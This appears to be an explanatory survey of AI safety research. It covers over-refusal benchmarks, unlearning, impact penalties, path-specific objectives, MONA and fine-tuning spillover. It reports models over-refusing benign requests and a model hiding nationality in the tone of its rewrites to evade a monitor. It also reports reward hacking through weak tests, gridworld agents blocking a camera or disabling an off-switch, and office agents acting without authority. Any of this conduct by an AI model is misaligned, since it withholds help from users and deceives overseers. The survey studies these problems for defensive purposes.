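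The share of mistakes also leaves out how much harm each error does. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and stricter training raises refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 97% and refusals of harmless ones from 2% to 3%. The model then refuses 2 more harmful requests and 99 more harmless ones. That could be a terrible result if the harmful requests are for rude limericks, but a very good one if they are for nerve agents. Röttger and colleagues accept some over-refusal for a similar reason. If a model answered any request framed as fiction, people could get dangerous instructions by asking for a scene in a novel.

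### Testing for over-refusal

XSTest was an early attempt to measure over-refusal systematically. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as figures of speech, historical events and questions about fictional characters. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by making small edits to the safe ones. For instance, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Three of the researchers read and classified the replies, counting a reply as a partial refusal if it both refused and helped.

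| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Adding a safety prompt made both Llama 2 and Mistral refuse more prompts, safe and unsafe alike. But GPT-4 refused as many unsafe prompts as Llama 2 did without its system prompt, and fully refused less than half as many safe ones. Most of GPT-4's mistakes were on questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

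XSTest soon became too easy. Cui and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all its safe prompts properly, so they built a much larger test. They had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each as five harmless prompts that a model might still refuse. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, along with 600 toxic ones for comparison. A harder set of about 1,000 contains only prompts that several leading models had refused, so high refusal rates on it partly reflect how the researchers chose the prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set and 73% of the full set.

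Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so most models seem to have become safer by refusing more prompts of both kinds. The earliest version of GPT-3.5-turbo tested refused 57% of the hard safe prompts and the latest only 13%, but the latest also refused only 62% of the toxic ones. The correlation doesn't make this trade-off unavoidable, since GPT-4 models refused about as few safe prompts as the latest GPT-3.5-turbo but far more toxic ones.

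Some prompts that OR-Bench labels safe are toxic. Cui and colleagues estimated that their voting models passed 16% of toxic prompts and 96% of safe ones. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic, about 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. The share is probably larger in the hard set, because models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts. A model that refuses very few prompts in the benchmark may therefore be answering a few it shouldn't.

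### Refusals by recent models

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. A higher rate could come from better judgement or from refusing more requests of every kind, so it means little without a matching test on benign requests.

The two rates have sometimes improved together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes high rates of harmless responses alongside "among the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model". OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But Claude Sonnet 5 showed the older pattern on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's coding tool, where Anthropic reports that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6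 but also over-refused more often. Each company tested its own models and chose which prompts counted as benign.

A model's refusal rate also doesn't count every block a user can encounter. The tests of harmful and benign requests for Opus 5 left out safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, including the classifiers that monitor live traffic. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic describes two-stage screening for cyber misuse. A probe first reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the flagged conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when the system flags a request.

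When harmful requests are rare, a second classifier can greatly reduce the share of blocks that are mistakes, but it adds little if it repeats the first one's errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the first stage flags 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It sends 99 harmful and 495 harmless requests to the second stage. If the second stage blocks 96% of those harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones, it blocks 95 and 20, so only 17% of the blocks are mistakes. But the harmless requests that reach the second stage are the ones that looked suspicious to the first. If the same features fool the second classifier, and it blocks 40% of these harmless requests, it blocks 198 of them, and 68% of the blocks are mistakes. The reward models that all favoured lists shared an error in the same way.

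### Training on matched pairs

If "kill" appears only in harmful training requests, a model can learn to treat the word itself as a reason to refuse. The obvious fix is to add harmless requests that contain it. In a contrastive pair, the two prompts differ only in the detail that should change the response. The model learns to refuse "How do I kill a person?" and to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" After enough such pairs, "kill" no longer predicts the correct response, and the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

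Xue and colleagues tried a version of this with their harmless rewrites. They trained the modified Llama 3 on harmful requests and either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 harmless examples based on the rewrites. Then they measured how often the model refused ordinary chat prompts and database questions, and how often it failed to refuse harmful requests.

| Harmless training examples | Chat prompts refused | Database questions refused | Harmful requests not refused |
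|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 1% | 86% |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 57% | 99% | 1% |
| 248 matched examples | 21% | 5% | 8% |

A few hundred well-chosen examples reduced wrongful refusals far more than thousands of general ones did. Refusals of database questions fell most, perhaps because words like "drop" and "execute" are easy to recognise as harmless in that context. But the comparison model was very weak, since it refused 99% of database questions, and even the better model refused four times as many chat prompts as it had before training.

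It also missed 8% of harmful requests instead of 1%. If 1% of requests are harmful and the chat prompts represent the rest, a model trained on the matched examples would answer roughly 540 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it missed. With reinforcement learning, refusals on a set of benign requests about sensitive subjects fell from 67% to 18%, but missed harmful requests rose from 8% to 25%. When the researchers returned to fine-tuning and used looser rewrites as the harmless examples, missed harmful requests fell to about 4% and refusals of chat prompts rose to 55–60%.

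Some of this trade-off may come from how the pairs are written. If every harmless version contains "legally", the model could learn to answer anything with that word in it, which would be easy to exploit. Cui and colleagues told their rewriting model to avoid words like "legal" and "safe" when making test prompts, and the same precaution would make sense in training.

Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that can misclassify answers. Röttger and colleagues found that a similar method marked GPT-4 as refusing to explain how to dispose of a dead hamster because GPT-4 began its answer by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster. Such errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 99% to 5%, but they make small differences unreliable.

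### Removing the knowledge instead

A refusal leaves the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak may still reach it. Unlearning is training that tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer collects a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. A simple version minimizes

L = −L_forget + λ L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's prediction errors on the two sets and λ controls how much the second one matters. Training raises the error on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set. The formula doesn't mention anything that is in neither set, so what happens to the rest of the model's knowledge depends on how it is connected to the examples.

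Much of this research uses *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), where WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *ICCU* (2026), it contains 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* also introduced an unlearning method called CUT, which was later developed into RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text while keeping its activations on other text mostly unchanged.

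The published questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. To test this proxy, the researchers used 122 biosecurity questions they had considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that unlearning removed more than the answers to the published questions, but it doesn't show what else the models lost.

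To check that unlearning preserves a model's other abilities, researchers usually use MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects from law to elementary mathematics. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), for instance, uses WMDP as the forget set, general facts from Wikidata as the retain set and MMLU to look for side effects. The method in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) brings accuracy on WMDP close to chance, and the evidence that it preserves other abilities is again a good score on MMLU.

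An average over 57 subjects can hide a lot of damage. If the subjects were equally large and unlearning reduced accuracy in one of them from 70% to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four answers, the overall score would fall by only 0.8 points. A hospital that used the model for questions in that subject would notice the damage much sooner. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites work by Ko and colleagues showing that fixed tests such as MMLU can miss collateral damage.

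### What happens to ordinary biology

Unlearning does the most collateral damage to knowledge close to the forget set. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), training a model to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also made it unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely in that sentence. The model can lose the fact about France or some of its grasp of what "capital" means, and training rewards either change.

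The same paper argues that unlearning hazardous biology probably disrupts many harmless biological concepts in this way. It cites Deeb and Roger's finding that further training on unrelated biology text can bring back the "unlearned" facts. If unlearning had mostly damaged general concepts that the dangerous facts relied on, repairing those concepts would restore the facts. This explanation fits the evidence, but the 84% was measured on capitals, and the figure for biology could be quite different.

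*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) examines the pattern more generally by measuring how close each retained example is to the forget set in the model's internal representations, and how much the model's output on that example changes. The closer examples changed more, even though the training was supposed to preserve them. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from three benchmarks built to measure this overlap. Standard methods (the paper counts RMU among them) can remove isolated knowledge, such as the biographies of invented authors, but struggle to suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related expertise.

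These results could mean that nearby knowledge is fragile for some other reason, such as being more specialised. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests the cause more directly. Researchers trained six small models on English Wikipedia, confining biology to chosen parameters so that it was separated from other knowledge to a different degree in each model. They then used three unlearning methods to remove biology from all six. For the same amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the others under two of the methods, and about three-quarters as much under the third. Since the data and the methods were the same, the overlap inside the model must cause some of the damage.

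But the forget set in that experiment was all of biology, and separating biology from history is much easier than separating dangerous virology from the virology in a medical textbook. *CRISP* (2025) attempts the finer separation by breaking a model's activations into features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of text. Encouragingly, some of the features it left alone concerned clinical research, anatomy and surgery. It also found features that hazardous and harmless text shared, and concluded that their context determines whether the content is harmful. But most of the shared features were for things like formatting and programming terms, so they provide little evidence about whether a biological fact can be dangerous in one context and useful in another.

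### When the same fact serves both uses

Cui and colleagues think a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting tricks to watch for. A useful answer explains how people steal from shops, and a shoplifter could easily get the same answer by claiming to own a shop.

A model that sees only the message has to treat everyone who sends it alike, so better training data can't help it separate harmful users from harmless ones. Suppose a fraction *q* of the senders mean harm. If the model refuses half of the time, it refuses half of the harmless users and half of the harmful ones. However often it refuses, a fraction 1 − *q* of its refusals are mistakes. The intended scope depends on whether the sender means harm, which isn't in the input, so the model can't have perfect specificity.

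The developer can still decide which error to prefer. If H is the harm from answering someone who means to misuse the information and B is the benefit of answering someone who doesn't, refusing is better when

*q*H > (1 − *q*)B

If 1% of the people asking a question mean harm, refusing makes sense only if the harm from answering one of them is more than 99 times the benefit of answering one of the others. That ratio is implausible for shoplifting tips, which shopkeepers can use too, but quite possible for a step in making a pathogen more infectious. A developer might reasonably refuse the pathogen question even if almost everyone who asks it is expected to be a student or a researcher.

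A model can also respond to a request without either refusing it or giving the harmful details, as Cui and colleagues note. It might tell the shopkeeper where to put the mirrors. This works when the harmless user needs less detail than the harmful one, but it fails for a vaccine researcher who needs the same detail an attacker would want.

Unlearning is even more rigid than refusal. A model's refusals can depend on what the user said earlier in the conversation, but unlearning removes a fact for every user. The model also loses any harmless explanation that depends on that fact. Even a method that removed only a single dual-use fact would still keep it from the vaccine researcher.

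The alternative is to find a signal other than the content. Anthropic allows Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable programs that software companies distribute. The two searches take similar skill, but defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. *q* should therefore be higher for binaries. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 blocks much less defensive work than Fable 5 did, and blocks work on binaries only slightly less. It admits that some people have innocent reasons for examining a binary. Attackers can also download open-source code.

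If Anthropic's filters on Fable 5.1 would block someone's security work, the company recommends Opus 5 with access through its Cyber Verification Program. The decision to allow a request then depends on who is asking as well as what they ask, and its accuracy depends on how well Anthropic judges applicants.

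## Objectives that leave some effects of an action out

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as moving objects or sending emails. Any of those actions can change things unrelated to its task. Developers can try to address this by designing the objective to penalize some effects of the agent's actions or to ensure that the agent gains nothing from them.

### The box and the vase

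*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward depends only on the box. The broken vase is a side effect, an unintended change that an agent makes to its surroundings, rather than an off-target change in its own behaviour.

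The designer could penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but it might then short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues suggest the designer wants something like "move the box, but avoid side effects as far as possible". They expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If so, a general penalty for changing things might prevent harmful side effects without listing them.

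The simplest penalty for side effects counts any difference from the starting state, but an agent with this penalty would also try to stop other people from changing anything. For a robot working in a room, a better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had stayed still, although a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause harm. The penalty also depends on how the designer represents the room, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

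### Making the agent pay for its impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into a baseline, which is the state to compare with, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

r − β d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s the actual state, s′ the baseline and d the deviation. The constant β sets the price of deviating. An agent can still make an omelette under this rule, because a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs. The few seconds it would save by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. (The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues used for correlated proxies is different, since it discourages unfamiliar behaviour whether or not that behaviour damages anything.)

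Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss of options:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls as the path gets longer, and is 0 if there is no path. Breaking a vase rules out every state in which that vase is intact, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

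Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend this idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts with a set of auxiliary reward functions. These represent goals that the agent doesn't have to pursue but should remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for slightly less, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

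Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the scale keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the box-moving robot has two auxiliary goals, displaying the vase and watering a plant by the window. The table treats each route as a single action. Its values are invented, except for λ = 0.67, which is Turner and colleagues' default. The scale is 10 + 10 = 20.

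| Action | Task reward | Q for the vase | Q for the plant | Penalty / scale | R_AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 1 | 2 | 10 | 8/20 = 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Walk round it | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.87 |

The robot walks round the vase. If λ were below about 0.29, it would walk through the vase, and if λ were above 18, it would leave the box where it was.

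The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains so that the agent is penalized for disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can do little for any goal, so disabling the switch makes it more able to pursue nearly all of them. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this gain. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also stop an agent from making desirable changes.

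Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The side effects to avoid included pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. With 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, an agent with a perfect model of its world avoided the side effect in all five, while an ordinary agent failed in three. Even five random goals were enough. This is surprising because the goals contained no information about crates or people, and the method probably worked because irreversible damage interferes with many goals at once. But a version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch, because it compared only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing, and the shutdown came a step later.

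Caution can also stop an agent from finishing its task. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable. The penalty then equalled the scale it was divided by, so finishing earned 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished.

### The trouble with doing nothing

Poor baselines lead to strange behaviour. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents penalised for most departures from it took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, many versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the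 belt to break.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as attainable utility preservation does, avoids both problems but assumes that doing nothing is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that an agent driving on a highway would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues add that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

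A more basic objection is that a large change isn't necessarily a bad one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the agent shuts the plant down if λ is high and still produces the toxic waste if it is low.

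The designer could choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about. Turner and colleagues suggest reusing goals from the agent's earlier tasks, so an agent that has learned to clean would avoid making messes. This would probably work for messes, but at the chemical plant someone would have to think of a goal that toxic waste interferes with and oxygen doesn't. Lindner and colleagues regard specifying such values as an open problem.

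Lindner and colleagues also disagree with Turner and colleagues about how easy it is to find λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good values may be very small, so the next step down could turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. The range is wide in the vase example, but a designer would not have a table showing where it lies.

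Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method to language-model agents and adjust λ automatically. They replace the Q-values, which are impractical to compute for such agents, with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for a cautious alternative, such as deferring to a person. After each action, the system updates

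λ(next) = λ + η(loss − α)

where the loss runs from 0 for no harm to 1, α is the rate of harm that the developer will tolerate and η controls the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, a full violation raises λ by 0.95η and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one violation. In tests on software repair and on games with ethical choices, violation rates came close to the chosen targets.

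This largely solves the problem of choosing λ, but the guarantee holds only if the cautious alternative is safe, and it covers only measured harm. The method chooses among the actions a trained agent proposes, so it doesn't change the goals the agent has learned.

### Ignoring one route to reward

A recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding articles that people like or by making people's tastes more predictable. Penalizing bad changes in taste would require someone to decide which tastes people ought to have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes removing the recommender's incentive to change tastes at all.

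"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. For a recommender system, users' preferences are an example. The designer draws a causal graph, whose arrows show what affects what. One path runs from the recommendation straight to the click, and another runs through the user's preferences to later clicks. The path-specific objective counts only the reward that doesn't depend on influencing preferences.

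To do this, the designer picks a default action ā, such as a random recommendation, and estimates what the user's preferences would be after it. Let Z(a) be the preferences that follow action *a*, and U the total number of clicks. An ordinary agent chooses *a* to maximize

E[U(a, Z(a))]

whereas the path-specific agent maximizes

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

Suppose a user clicks on gardening articles 60% of the time and on celebrity gossip 50% of the time, but reading gossip today would raise its rate to 90% tomorrow. If the recommender shows whatever gets the most clicks tomorrow, showing gardening today leads to an expected 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 clicks over the two days and showing gossip leads to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so an ordinary recommender chooses gossip. The path-specific objective calculates tomorrow's clicks as if the user's tastes had developed under the default action. If the default action would have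 left those tastes unchanged, gossip scores only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 against gardening's 1.2, so the recommender chooses gardening and gets 0.2 fewer expected clicks than the ordinary one.

The lost reward can be much larger. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay put, so it takes the long path and earns 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It has no incentive to push people into rivers, but it doesn't try to keep them out either.

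Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where seeing an article made users more interested in its subject. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

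The main objection is that an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them, perhaps badly. For example, the articles a user finds most interesting might also radicalize them. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and say that the method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, though, even if a single example can disprove it.

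The designer also has to draw the graph correctly, and in most cases experiments can't identify the effect of a single path over several steps without further assumptions. In a simulation, the designer can calculate what would have happened. With real people, the designer has to estimate what they would have believed if they had read something else. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is partly a moral choice. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence users' loyalty to the service, and someone worried about addictive apps might disagree.

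### Judging each step before its results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents that doesn't require the designer to identify the delicate parts of the world. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to value an action for the rewards that come later, including rewards that it obtains by deceiving whoever checks its work. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" means that training ignores all later rewards. At each step, the agent learns to maximize only

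r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

This removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn an undeserved reward that none would earn alone. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024.

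In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests that were easy to pass, so its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

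In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one example, it described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using it.

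The monitor did little to cause the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid nationality in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third setting was a gridworld in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, but the MONA agent did not.

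The overseer has to judge actions without seeing how they turn out. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on how a frozen copy of the model decided each rewritten application. The model soon learned to influence the copy through tone, and the reward hacking returned. Other ways of judging actions fall between a plain human prediction and full knowledge of the outcome. In general, the more the approval depends on real outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

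MONA can't learn brilliant strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be very unlikely to learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. They thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

MONA also does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming setting, the model could write code that returns the expected answer to each test. Flattering a user takes only one step too. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such hacks are usually easier to detect, and that developers should make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge. This is reasonable for a programming task, but less reassuring for an agent that can do serious damage with a single command or persuade the overseer that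 a bad action is a good one. MONA removes only the incentive that comes from this training, so a model that acquired a habit of cheating elsewhere might keep it.

A good judge may be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used the original researchers' data to confirm that ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time in the gridworld, compared with 0% for MONA with a perfect judge. The best agent trained with a learned judge didn't hack its reward either, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect judge. The absence of hacking is not much evidence for the method when the agent rarely does its task, although these were small pilot runs and a larger budget might improve the result.

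### An office assistant and two Sams

Language-model agents that handle email and calendars can also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent did something it had no authority to do, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Among the runs that completed the user's request, the rate was 12.8%. The researchers built a trap into every task, so the rate in ordinary office work is probably lower.

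Ambiguous requests had the highest violation rate, at 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other traps. Suppose a user has meetings with two people called Sam and asks an assistant to "move my meeting with Sam to Thursday". Moving either meeting changes the calendar by about the same amount, so an impact penalty gives the assistant no reason to prefer the right one. A path-specific objective could remove any benefit from cancelling a colleague's booking to free a room, but the assistant doesn't move the wrong meeting to gain something. Under MONA, an overseer would reject the mistake if they knew which Sam the user meant, but might otherwise approve it.

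All three methods spare the designer from listing every bad effect, but someone still has to decide which effects the user has authorized. They do this by choosing the auxiliary goals, deciding which parts of the world count as delicate, or picking an overseer who knows what the user wants. None of these choices can recover information missing from the request.

The assistant could ask which Sam the user means. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high impact penalty as a signal to ask a person for feedback, as well as to discourage the action. This would help when the assistant is about to email the entire company. But moving one meeting has so little impact that any threshold low enough to catch a mix-up between two Sams would also make the assistant ask about nearly everything else.

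## Why a small update changes unrelated outputs

Even a well-designed objective changes a model through its parameters, and a language model uses the same parameters for every reply. If training adjusts a parameter to make the model decline legal questions, any medical answer that depends on that parameter changes too. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call this kind of change spillover, prove that some of it is unavoidable under certain conditions, and derive a lower limit on its size.

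### A model with two weights

Suppose a very simple model gives each question a refusal score. It describes a question with two numbers, called features. The shared feature is 2 for every question, and might represent the fixed prompt text that comes before all of them. The legal feature is 1 for a legal question and 0 for a medical one. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

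score = w_shared × (shared feature) + w_legal × (legal feature)

Both weights start at zero. The firm trains the model on one legal question to raise that question's score from 0 to 1.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This direction depends on the gradient of the score, which lists how much the score changes per unit of change in each weight. For the legal question the gradient is (2, 1), so every step raises the shared weight twice as much as the legal weight. Training ends with weights of (0.4, 0.2), which give the legal question a score of 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. The medical question now scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, although the firm never trained on it.

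The model could have learned the same thing without spillover. If the firm also requires the medical score to stay at zero, which is roughly what a retain set does, the only solution is (0, 1).

| Training | Final weights | Change in legal score | Change in medical score | Distance the weights move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Gradient descent, stopped halfway | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
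| No medical change allowed | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The solution without spillover is more than twice as far from the starting weights as the one gradient descent finds. In a linear model, gradient descent always finds the closest solution that fits the examples, and here the closest solution relies mostly on the shared feature. Stopping early doesn't help, because the medical score still rises by 0.8 for every 1 that the legal score rises. Penalizing weight changes has the same effect as stopping early in this example. Mukherjee and colleagues got results that fit this pattern when they trained language models more gently.

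The same calculation works approximately for one small step of training in any smooth model. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output for input x, η the learning rate and e the gap between the desired output and the current one. A step on x changes the output for another input x′ by about

η × e × (∇f(x) · ∇f(x′))

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. For the legal question with itself this product is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, and for the legal question with the medical one it is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, which is where the ratio of 0.8 comes from. If the shared feature were 0.5 instead of 2, the medical score would rise by only 0.2. It would stay exactly the same only if the product were zero.

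### Tangent space and overlap

Training on several examples can combine their gradients in different proportions. The tangent space of the examples is the set of all directions in which these combinations could move the parameters. For the single legal question, it is the line through the origin and (2, 1).

Awasthi and colleagues measure spillover on an evaluation distribution, which can be any population of inputs. If a developer chooses inputs outside the intended scope, this is a measure of off-target change:

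Spillover loss = ½ × average of (output after − output before)²

The medical question's spillover loss is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32.

Tangent-space overlap describes how sensitive the evaluation outputs are to movement within the tangent space. For each direction v of length 1 in that space, we calculate the average of (∇f(x) · v)² over the evaluation inputs. The square of the overlap, γ², is the smallest of these averages:

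γ² = min over v of E[(∇f(x) · v)²]

If γ is above zero, moving the parameters in any direction given by the fine-tuning examples changes the evaluation outputs. The two-weight model has only one such direction, (2, 1)/√5. Its dot product with the medical gradient, (2, 0), is 4/√5, so γ² = 16/5 = 3.2.

### The lower bound

Leaving out a scaling factor that we can set to 1, the theorem is

Spillover loss ≥ c × (γ‖r₀‖/σ)²

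Here ‖r₀‖ is the size of the model's error on the fine-tuning examples before training, which is also the size of the change the developer wants. σ is the most that the outputs on those examples, taken together, can change when the parameters move one unit from their starting values, and c is an unspecified positive constant. The bound increases with the overlap and with ‖r₀‖.

For a linear model, c is ½. In the example, ‖r₀‖ = 1 and σ² = 5, so the bound is ½ × 3.2/5 = 0.32, which is exactly the spillover we found. Awasthi and colleagues' sketch of the linear case omits the ½, which would give a minimum of 0.64, an impossible value because it exceeds the actual spillover. The general theorem is unaffected because its constant is unspecified. With more examples, the actual spillover can be well above the bound.

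The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Training uses gradient descent with small steps on a squared-error loss, and continues until the model fits the fine-tuning examples.
- No fine-tuning output is redundant, meaning that the parameters can change each one separately.
- The gradients change smoothly as the parameters move.
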